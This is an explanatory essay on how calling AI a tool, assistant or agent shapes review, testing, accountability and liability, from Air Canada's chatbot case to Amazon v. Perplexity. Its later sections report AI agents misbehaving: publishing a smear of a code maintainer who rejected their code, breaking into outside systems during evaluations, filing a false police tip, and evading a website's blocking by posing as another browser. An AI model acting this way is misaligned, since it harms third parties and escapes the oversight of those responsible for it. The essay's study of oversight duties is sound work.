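# How labels like tool, assistant and agent shape oversight duties for AI systems

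## What tool, assistant and agent mean, and what oversight duties are

Companies, public offices and journalists label artificial intelligence (AI) systems as tools, assistants, agents and occasionally employees. These labels carry different assumptions about who is in charge. "Tool" implies that the user is responsible for the result. "Assistant" implies that the system helps a person who directs it and makes the decisions. "Agent" implies that the system chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, perhaps with nobody watching. A seller can apply any of these labels to the same software, which raises the question of how the choice affects the people and institutions responsible for overseeing it.

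Oversight duties are duties to review, test, approve, monitor, disclose or answer for a system. Suppose a hospital wants software to screen applications for nursing jobs. Its purchasing office may have to examine the vendor's security and data practices before anyone signs a contract (review before purchase). Its personnel department may have to run old applications through the software to check whether it rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones (testing). A recruiter may have to approve every rejection before the hospital sends it (human sign-off), and the hospital may have to tell applicants that software ranks them (disclosure). Liability, the duty to answer for harm, usually arises after something has gone wrong. Desai and Riedl give an example in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was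 available, and the airline refused to give it. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it could not be liable for what the chatbot had said.

A label might affect such duties through framing, which means presenting a thing so that some of its features stand out and others recede. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, illustrated this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, compared with 22 percent when told that 400 people would die under the same programme. Entman drew attention to what a frame omits as well as what it includes, and he noted, following the sociologist William Gamson, that a single term can convey a whole frame. He also warned that a frame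 in a text may not affect readers, who bring their own ideas to it.

### Names, descriptions and legal definitions

People arguing about labels often mix up a product's marketing name, the everyday description of it and its legal definition. The vendor chooses the marketing name, as LinkedIn did when it gave the name Hiring Assistant to a product that finds job candidates and asks them screening questions. Everyday descriptions are less consistent. The trade publication HR Dive used "assistant", "tool" and "AI agent" for the product in the first three sentences of its report on the launch. Reworked, another trade outlet, wrote "Hiring Agent" in one paragraph and "Hiring Assistant" in the next. Workday (2026) calls part of its candidate-screening software Recruiting Agent but describes it as helping managers to make "informed, confident decisions", which sounds much more like an assistant.

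A legal definition helps decide whether a law covers a system, and lawmakers need not adopt the market's vocabulary. The European Union's AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that legislators deliberately defined "AI system" by function, roughly as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The US Congress did use the word "agent". Since October 2000, the U.S. Code has contained a definition of "electronic agent" that covers a program that independently initiates an action, or responds to electronic records, without a person's review at the time. A fairly simple program could meet that definition, whatever its maker calls it.

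Such definitions are hard to draft. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI covers systems that "can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives, using AI agents". *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that the framework still lacks a generally acceptable definition of an agent.

### Who starts, who chooses, who approves

Tools, assistants and agents can be told apart by who starts the action, who chooses the steps and who approves the result. With a tool, a person does all three. For example, a recruiter who filters a spreadsheet for applicants with a nursing licence starts the filter, picks the criterion and judges the list. With an assistant, a person makes the request and accepts or rejects the result, but the system works out some of the steps. An agent chooses the steps itself. It may also start by itself, for example when an e-mail arrives, and its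 results can take effect before anyone has looked at them. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) treats OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, as a turning point. Operator types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser to order groceries or book flights with limited human involvement, whereas earlier models only produced content.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They imagine one system with the same model, software and research task at every level, and vary only how much it involves the user. Autonomy, on their account, is a design decision separate from capability. A simple system that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before each action. They find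 the "copilot" metaphor apt for the lowest level, where the user is the operator and stays in charge throughout. OpenAI's Operator, despite its name, belongs one level higher, as they point out in a footnote. If they are right, a label that fits a product at purchase may stop fitting once the customer changes the settings.

A hypothetical product screens résumés. A recruiter enters the requirements and a minimum score once for each vacancy. Every night the software reads the new applications, scores and ranks them, and writes rejection letters to everyone below the minimum. It sends the letters after five days unless a recruiter stops them. The vendor could sell this product as a tool, an assistant or an agent.

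| Label | Vendor's description | Who starts? | Who chooses the steps? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | "Sorts applications by the criteria you set" | The recruiter, by opening the vacancy | The recruiter, through the criteria | The recruiter, who reads the ranking |
| Assistant | "Prepares your shortlist and drafts your letters" | The recruiter, by asking for a shortlist | The software, within the recruiter's instructions | The recruiter, who can stop any letter |
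| Agent | "Screens every applicant and handles the replies" | The software, every night | The software | Nobody, unless a recruiter steps in |

None of the vendor's descriptions is false, but each is selective in Entman's sense. The tool description leaves out the letters, the assistant description presents a right to intervene as if it were approval, and the agent description obscures the recruiter's criteria. For an applicant who scores just below the minimum, the five-day rule is the most important thing about the product, and only the agent description suggests it. A court might well disregard all three descriptions and consider what the software does to applicants.

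### The older meaning of "agent"

In law, an agent is a party that acts on another's behalf. Desai and Riedl quote the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law on agency. Under it, agency arises when a principal agrees that another person will act for the principal and under the principal's control, and that person consents. The agent then owes the principal loyalty and care, but has some room to choose how to carry out the principal's instructions. In Desai and Riedl's example, an employee told to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning can probably choose a $150 courier over a $75 postal service without asking, because a reasonable person would take the instruction to allow it.

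Software also fills in steps, but it does not consent to anything, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the technical definition of an AI agent does not require a legal person. Desai and Riedl write that agents in computer science are tools that extend what people can do, while a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. On their account, an AI agent is a kind of tool. An assistant can also be an agent. Desai and Riedl cite a 2024 definition by Iason Gabriel and colleagues in which an AI assistant is "an artificial agent with a natural language interface" that plans and carries out actions for its user.

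The two meanings of "agent" are easy to confuse because many AI agents do act on someone's behalf. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* found both in the governance literature, where some writers discuss agentic AI as an autonomous system or tool for reaching a goal and others as the agent of a particular principal. A buyer who has the legal meaning in mind may assume that someone has set the limits of the system's authority and takes responsibility for what it does, when the vendor may have meant only that it runs by itself.

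### The argument over software agents in the 1990s

This confusion is decades old. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) traces the word in AI research to a 1973 paper and says its use grew rapidly in the 1990s. By 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings were warning that "agent" might become a "noise term".

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to define "agent" in a way that excluded ordinary programs. They collected ten existing definitions and checked whether a payroll program would count as an agent under them. Often it did, or nearly did. A leading textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that if input counts as perceiving and output as acting, every program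 is an agent. Their own definition requires a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. The payroll program fails because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for the next call. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might qualify. They conceded that a thermostat also qualifies.

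By that test the résumé screener is probably not an agent, since its letters do not normally alter the applications it reads the next night. It probably doesn't meet the newer criteria Bent proposes either, which require a measurable effect on the environment, pursuit of a goal through multi-step planning, and a lasting representation of the environment's state. The screener affects its environment but hardly plans. Researchers built these definitions to sort systems by how they work, so a supervisor who relied on them could miss what most needs watching, which is that the screener turns people down without anyone's approval.

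Responsibility became a prominent issue in 1997, when Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the future of software at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots on a screen, which users filtered with sliders for length, year or popularity. Maes argued for software that has information about its user's preferences, acts unprompted, keeps running while the user does other things and adapts over time. One of her examples, Kasbah, bargained over second-hand goods. An owner could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months. She called such software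 an "agent" because it acts for its user as a travel agent does, an analogy that joins the two meanings of the word.

Shneiderman objected that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermines human responsibility. He pointed to press articles that blamed computers for failures caused by programmers or operators. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but did not see why the problem was specific to agents rather than software in general. Neither had experimental evidence of how the word affects users. Maes had chosen applications where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Wrongly rejecting a job application does more harm, so her relaxed view of delegation does not carry over to hiring without further argument.

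The debate also included an early case of a company dropping the label "agent" but keeping the function. Maes had co-founded Firefly, a company whose website recommended entertainment. Shneiderman said that the company used to be called Agents, Inc., and that he could no longer find the word "agents" in the site's description of its system. Maes replied that the agent was still there, monitoring users' preferences and making recommendations out of sight.

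### Three routes from a label to oversight

A label can affect oversight by changing how people behave. A recruiter who thinks of the screener as a tool may be more suspicious of its rankings than one who thinks of it as a colleague, but this would need to be tested. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, that varied only the term for a decision-making system. The term changed how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. The ten terms included "algorithm", "robot" and "decision support system", but not "tool", "assistant" or "agent", and the studies measured people's opinions rather than how carefully they would check a list of candidates.

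A label can also affect who reviews a system. If the hospital's purchasing form describes the screener as an office tool, it may go to the staff who approve spreadsheets and calendars. If the form calls it an "AI agent", the same software may go to a committee that includes lawyers and security specialists, who ask different questions.

The remaining route is through which rules apply to a system. Every rule has a trigger, the condition that decides whether a duty applies. If a hospital policy requires extra testing for "AI agents", the trigger is a word, and a vendor can avoid the testing by choosing another word. Under a function-based definition, which depends on what a system does or how people use it, renaming the system should make no difference, at least on paper. The routes can also have opposite effects on oversight. Calling the screener an "agent" might send it to a stricter committee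 while also encouraging recruiters to feel that the machine is responsible for the rejections.

People hold four competing views on what to do about labels. Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that people should call AI a tool, because the word keeps humans in control of it and therefore responsible. Others hold that a system that takes actions should be called an agent, so that the people around it supervise it as something that acts. Advocates of function-based rules want duties to depend on what a system does, whatever it is called. Some scholars in science studies, which examines how science and technology work as social institutions, argue that institutions settle labels through boundary-work, which means defining a category in a way that protects their own authority.

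## The view that AI should be called a tool so that people stay responsible

Margaryan wrote her essay in reply to the historian Yuval Harari, who said on *The Daily Show* that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent" because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. She argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate its own conduct and reflect on it, and that machines currently do none of these things. She rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator for much the same reason. She wants a human "at the helm", a stronger demand than a human "in the loop", because the human in the loop may be there mainly to serve the machine.

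Another argument for calling AI a tool concerns responsibility and does not depend on a theory of agency. Only people and organisations can answer for harm, because nobody can fine, dismiss or imprison a program. Saying "the AI decided" leaves out those people and organisations. The name for the technology should therefore draw attention to them, and "tool" does so because it implies a maker and a user.

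### Who can answer for harm

Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) argued, fifteen years before Margaryan, that responsibility for what a robot does should follow the rules for any other tool, because people design, manufacture and operate robots and determine their goals. By "slaves" she means servants that people own. She compares blaming a robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the US-run prison in Iraq, as "bad apples" while ignoring the chain of command. She also gives the example of an unstaffed railway station, which works well until a train misses its stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or find passengers a taxi to the airport. The company has saved on wages but lowered its responsibility for service to what a machine can provide.

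In a conference keynote, *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (2026), Bryson defines an agent as anything that brings about change, as a chemical agent does, and a moral agent as one that society holds responsible for its actions. She doesn't object to the word "agent" itself, but she objects when people treat software as a moral agent merely because it acts. Margaryan agrees with her about responsibility but would not call AI an agent at all.

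Lawmakers could change who can answer for harm, as they did when they made companies legal persons. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that most legal systems could give AI legal personality but that all of them should refrain for now. One danger is that corporations would shift blame onto "synthetic agents of their own making". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by contrast, suggests that legal personhood for an autonomous agent could sometimes help to manage the risk that responsibility for such agents becomes so diffuse that it loses its force.

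Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) describes a dispute between an AI agent and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib. Shambaugh rejected code submitted by the agent, which was built with the OpenClaw platform. The agent then researched him and published a post that presented his routine review as prejudice. The person responsible for the agent later contacted him, but anonymously. Bryson defines accountability as a society's capacity to trace responsibility. By that standard, accountability was missing here even though a responsible person existed, and calling the agent a tool would not have identified that person.

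### Sentences with nobody in them

*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, objects to the phrase "AI makes a decision" because it conflates the software's output with somebody's decision to use that output. With the résumé screener, the software produces a score, but a recruiter chose the minimum score and the hospital lets the letters go out after five days. Describing all of this as "the AI rejected her" leaves out the recruiter and the hospital.

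Brookings wants lawmakers to write that systems "score", "rank" or "classify", and to reserve "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects. A statute could specify which contractor runs a face-matching algorithm, who developed it, and with what data and thresholds, instead of using the phrase "AI verifies identity". Brookings expects such precision to help only "at the margin" and acknowledges that many American state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor.

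Companies have reasons to prefer the vaguer word "agentic". In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) suggest that there may be an incentive to convince the public that models are agentic, because this can deflect blame from corporations and developers. The word also helps sell software, so a company that uses it is not necessarily trying to avoid blame.

Laws can also describe AI systems as if they act with intent. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, point to the EU AI Act's ban on systems that "deploy" subliminal techniques or use "purposefully" manipulative ones. They think these words direct enforcement towards what the system intended instead of which people configured it. Their example is weaker than it looks, because the ban applies to placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, which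 people and companies do. As they acknowledge, the Act also does not require the provider to have intended significant harm. They call the systems "agents" throughout, so someone can object to saying that a system "decides" without preferring to call it a "tool". Researchers have begun to test whether wording leads readers to shift blame, by calling a system an employee or making it the subject of a sentence.

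Worries about naming in AI go back at least to 1976, when McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) applied the criticism to later research, including tests named after the skills that researchers hope they measure. Mitchell accepted that experts may use such words as shorthand, but thought the words could mislead the public and unconsciously influence the experts as well.

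McDermott was worried about bad science rather than liability, and his remedy, a meaningless name such as G0034, does not favour "tool". The word "tool" implies that a user is in control, so it could also be a wishful mnemonic when applied to the résumé screener. Margaryan herself warns that people can become too dependent on their tools and on the logic built into them.

### The airline and its chatbot

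The Air Canada case is the standard legal example for the tool view, although only a few hundred dollars were at stake. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied well within the 90 days. An Air Canada representative eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline and Moffatt could not agree on a refund.

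In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

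The decision fits the claim that only people and organisations can answer for harm. It offers less support for the claim that the label matters, because the tribunal did not rely on the word "tool" and said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. Calling the chatbot an "agent" would not normally have helped the airline either, since companies usually answer for what their human agents tell customers on their behalf. The tribunal inferred the idea of a separate legal entity from an argument the airline did not explain, so the case is also weak evidence that companies use labels to escape liability. Business Law Today cautions that this was not a court decision.

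The case also shows that calling a chatbot a "tool" can leave unclear who its user is. If the user of a tool is responsible for the result, Moffatt could count as the user, having typed the question. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another, and left the duty of care with the company that had put the chatbot there. Bryson and Margaryan would presumably agree, but they would have to specify that the chatbot was the airline's tool, not the passenger's.

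### When the operator takes the blame

The same ambiguity can hurt people who work with automated systems. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The metaphor comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, by making it appear faultless.

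One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Brazil to France in 2009 when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves, without the automatic protections that normally prevent a stall. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected its own reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

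French investigators named several causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and gaps in the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. Elish connects this focus on the pilots with American aviation rules, which make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. The rules also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover after that counts as the pilot's failure.

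Elish was writing about accidents rather than labels, and nobody had sold these aircraft as tools. When Airbus introduced an earlier model with similar controls, an aviation expert told a newspaper that it would be smart enough to protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Even so, a rule that makes the user of a tool responsible would produce the same result. A recruiter with five days to stop several hundred rejection letters would be responsible for letters they had no time to read.

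Responsibility does not automatically pass to the designers when an operator loses control. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. An AI system left some participants all six possible actions and others four, two or one. Participants with a single option held the developer no more responsible than those with all six.

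Defenders of "tool" can reply that the label was never meant to make only the operator responsible. Bryson wrote that damage is "ordinarily" the operator's fault, but that the manufacturer may be at fault if it built the system badly, and that ultimate responsibility lies with those who set the conditions in which others work. Brookings wants statutes to name developers and deployers as well as operators. Elish would accept much of this. She thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot be, but complains that "human error" generally means the operator's error and not the designer's. She also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and its operators had almost no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned.

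The reply works less well for Flight 447, where, on Elish's account, the automated system performed as designed after the sensors froze. A rule about bad manufacturing might cover the sensors, but not the decision to hand control to startled pilots in an emergency. To cover that decision, the law has to hold someone responsible for the design, and the word "tool" doesn't indicate who. Calling the system an "agent" has the opposite weakness of moving responsibility to a machine that cannot bear it, so that the responsibility disappears. Lasser-Chere and colleagues call this the mirror case of the crumple zone.

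### Tools that generate and evaluate

Supporters of "tool" also expect the word to discourage talk of machines acting by themselves. Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, offers some evidence against this from the titles and abstracts of 366 peer-reviewed publications on generative AI in higher education. They date from November 2022 to August 2026 and total about 91,000 words. Poudyal counted how often a term for AI preceded a verb of action in the same sentence, with at most six words between them. "ChatGPT generates feedback" would count, for example, but "AI governance" would not. Poudyal also sorted the publications into four groups by how they mainly presented AI.

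| AI presented mainly as | Publications | Descriptions of AI acting, per 100 publications |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that people use | 146 | 119.2 |
| A proxy that does work expected of students | 46 | 89.1 |
| A conversation partner or tutor | 48 | 87.5 |
| Infrastructure for policy, assessment or governance | 126 | 75.4 |

Publications that presented AI as a tool were therefore the ones that most often described it as acting. Poudyal's explanation is that descriptions of tools tend to list what the tools can do. The differences should be read with caution because the counting rule does not account for negation, many publications mix several ways of presenting AI, and the rates are not adjusted for abstract length. Scholars writing about education may also use "tool" differently from vendors or legislators. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that people who call AI a tool will stop describing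 it as an actor.

It is less clear that such descriptions do any harm. No sentence in the collection made AI responsible for anything, and the only one that linked AI directly with accountability denied that AI was accountable. But the collection rarely mentioned developers or vendors. Terms for them appeared 25 times, compared with 2,050 for AI. Of 166 expressions of obligation or answerability, two applied to providers and 33 to nobody in particular. Poudyal proposes spelling out each duty. Instead of "verify AI outputs", a paper could say that students must check factual claims and citations before submission, that teachers set the standard of evidence, and that the institution handles disputes.

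## The view that AI systems that act should be called agents and supervised as such

Poudyal's advice that students check factual claims before submission works because they decide when to hand in the essay. The résumé screener sends rejections without waiting for the recruiter, who may open the ranking a week later and discover a mistake too late to stop the letters. People who favour the label "agent" start from cases like this. They want buyers, colleagues and regulators to understand from the name that somebody has to supervise what the system does along the way, as well as what it produces at the end.

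An agent can also reach a satisfactory result by unacceptable steps. Suppose a shopper asks an agent for the cheapest kettle with good reviews, and the agent enters the shopper's password on a fraudulent site before finding the right kettle on a genuine one. A shopper who checks only the basket won't learn that the password was exposed. Kolt adds that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may work badly for software that makes hard-to-interpret decisions at a speed and scale no employee could match.

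None of this requires software to have intentions. Margaryan rejected the word "agent" partly because software lacks them. Alan Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. On their account, a system is more agentic if it pursues a goal, if nobody has specified how it should reach that goal, if it affects the world without a person in between, and if it plans over long periods. By these measures, the résumé screener is at least partly agentic, because its letters reach applicants directly.

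### Tool AI and the pressure to let it act

One alternative is to build only systems that cannot act. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute feared that a very powerful system would pursue a badly chosen goal. Karnofsky replied that a powerful system could instead be a "tool AI" like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but does not drive the car.

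Readers questioned whether the distinction between tools and agents would hold. In a discussion under the post *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", if we taboo the words?*, participants considered a system that only writes reports and has the goal of getting rid of a patient's disease. It predicts that a sufficiently terrifying report will lead to the patient's death, which would also get rid of the disease. One participant argued that this system is still an agent in spirit, because a real tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it. The same participant conceded that as the distinction became more specific, it was harder to believe that almost all powerful AI systems of the near future would be tools.

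In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen accepted that tool AI might be safer but doubted that people would settle for it. Humans who must approve and execute every action slow the system down, so a competitor who removes them gains an advantage. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that has learned to choose actions can use the same skill to choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database.

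The commercial part of this argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, explains that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The part about intelligence is harder to judge because language models acquired much of their ability by predicting fixed text. Developers turned them into agents afterwards, through further training and by connecting them to browsers and other software. One model can therefore power both a tool and an agent, so it makes more sense to label the installed product than the model inside it.

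A single buyer can still choose Karnofsky's option. The hospital could set the screener to rank applicants without sending any letters. But Gwern's argument suggests that after a few weeks of approving several hundred letters by hand, the recruiters would ask the vendor to switch automatic sending back on.

### The duties proposed for agents

Agents have already acted on other people's systems without permission. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that METR, an independent evaluator, later investigated. Anthropic disclosed four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Both developers already knew that these systems could act, so a better name would probably not have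 prevented the incidents, and the case for the label has to rest on the duties that come with it.

Governments have begun to write such duties down. A minister launched Singapore's framework for agentic AI at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance for organisations on deploying agents responsibly. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and bounding risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly. The agency responsible for the framework issued an updated version on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).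 In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents. Researchers, including Chan, have worked out some of the technical details. Six duties emerge from this work.

The first is to name a human owner. For the screener this could be the hospital's head of recruitment, whose name goes into a register before the software first runs. The owner needs the authority to change the settings and enough time to look at what the software does. An agent bought from someone else still needs an owner. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework also applies to organisations that use third-party agents. It also advises organisations to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval.

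Limited permissions restrict what an agent can reach. The screener needs to read applications for open vacancies and draft letters, but it does not need the files of current staff. The hospital could also allow it to send no more than twenty rejections a night and hold the rest for a recruiter. An account without access to staff files keeps the software out even if it malfunctions, whereas an instruction to leave them alone works only if the software complies. NIST's cybersecurity centre has proposed a project to explore how to authenticate agents, define their permissions and enforce those permissions as agents move between databases and other systems. Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* reports that the project may lead to a demonstration using existing standards for identity and access.

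An agent also needs an identity that others can recognise. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that show outsiders that they are dealing with an agent and which one it is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to the legal identity of a person or company. For example, Scott Shambaugh, the programmer attacked in a blog post, knew that he was dealing with an AI agent but not whose it was. A drawback of identification is that websites can also use it to track agents or turn them away.

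A log records what an agent received, did and changed. A useful log for the screener would include the criteria in force that night, each applicant's score, and whether a recruiter opened a letter before it went out. An auditor could then tell whether a recruiter approved a rejection or just let five days pass. *Visibility into AI Agents* pairs such logs with real-time monitoring, because a log helps explain harm but does not stop it. Logs of job applications contain a lot of personal information, so the hospital would have to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

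Stopping an agent can require more than switching it off. If the hospital switches off the screener at night, three hundred letters may still be waiting to go out from its mail system. A proper stop has to cancel the queue and withdraw the software's access to other systems. Chan and colleagues suggest "rollbacks" that undo what an agent has done, although a rollback cannot fully undo a rejection that an applicant has already read. It also matters who or what triggers the stop. The pilots of Flight 447 could take control of their aircraft, but only in an emergency that they did not understand. The hospital would do better to have the screener pause automatically when, for example, it rejects twice as many applicants as usual.

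Finally, incident reports inform people who can act on what went wrong, including people outside the organisation. These reports need to be prompt. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported that October. A reporting duty would have to set a deadline and specify who must receive the report. It would also need a contact address for outsiders, because they will often notice the harm first.

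The duties depend on one another. An owner without logs has little to review, and an outsider who cannot identify an agent does not know where to report it. So far, most of these duties are only recommended. Conventus Law notes that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The American work isn't binding either, although Pillsbury expects it to influence regulators' expectations and purchasing standards. Some vendors would also call a program that only suggests meeting times an agent, and the full set of duties would be excessive for it.

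### Amazon v. Perplexity

The duty to identify an agent has already led to a lawsuit. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional "Assistant" that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The user's browser carries out the instructions and is the only part of the system that communicates with Amazon.

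Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself. Browsers send websites a short line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the browser. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) complained that Comet passed itself off as Google Chrome. He wrote that when Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got around it.

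Kaba argued that Amazon cannot monitor agents or protect customers' data if it cannot tell agents from people, and he cited reports that attackers could trick Comet into handing over information. He also complained that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option and spoil a carefully designed shopping experience. The second complaint suggests a commercial motive. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Perplexity had accused Amazon of trying to protect the "pervasive advertising" it shows to shoppers. The security concern and the commercial motive can both be real. This makes the case awkward for supporters of agent identifiers, because a website can use the same information to guard against dangerous agents and to shut out useful ones.

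Amazon's conditions of use include special "Agent Terms", and whether these terms apply to Perplexity's Comet depends partly on whether Comet is an agent. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that a Perplexity executive denied that Comet was "agentic", contrary to the company's marketing. If that is accurate, Perplexity used the label to attract customers but dropped it when it brought obligations.

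Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that the order would stop Comet from making purchases on Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order about a week later and threw it out on 4 August.

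The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the appeals court read "whoever" to mean a person. The court held that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Because the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon, the court concluded that the user had accessed the site. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use AI to shop. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the court's conclusion right both legally and technically.

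The label "tool" probably mattered less to the outcome than the quotation suggests, since calling the Assistant an agent would not have made it a person either. Ropes & Gray stress that the outcome depended on how Perplexity had built the product, and that a system whose servers contact a website directly might fare differently. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. It also did not decide that agents may generally hide what they are, and it confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

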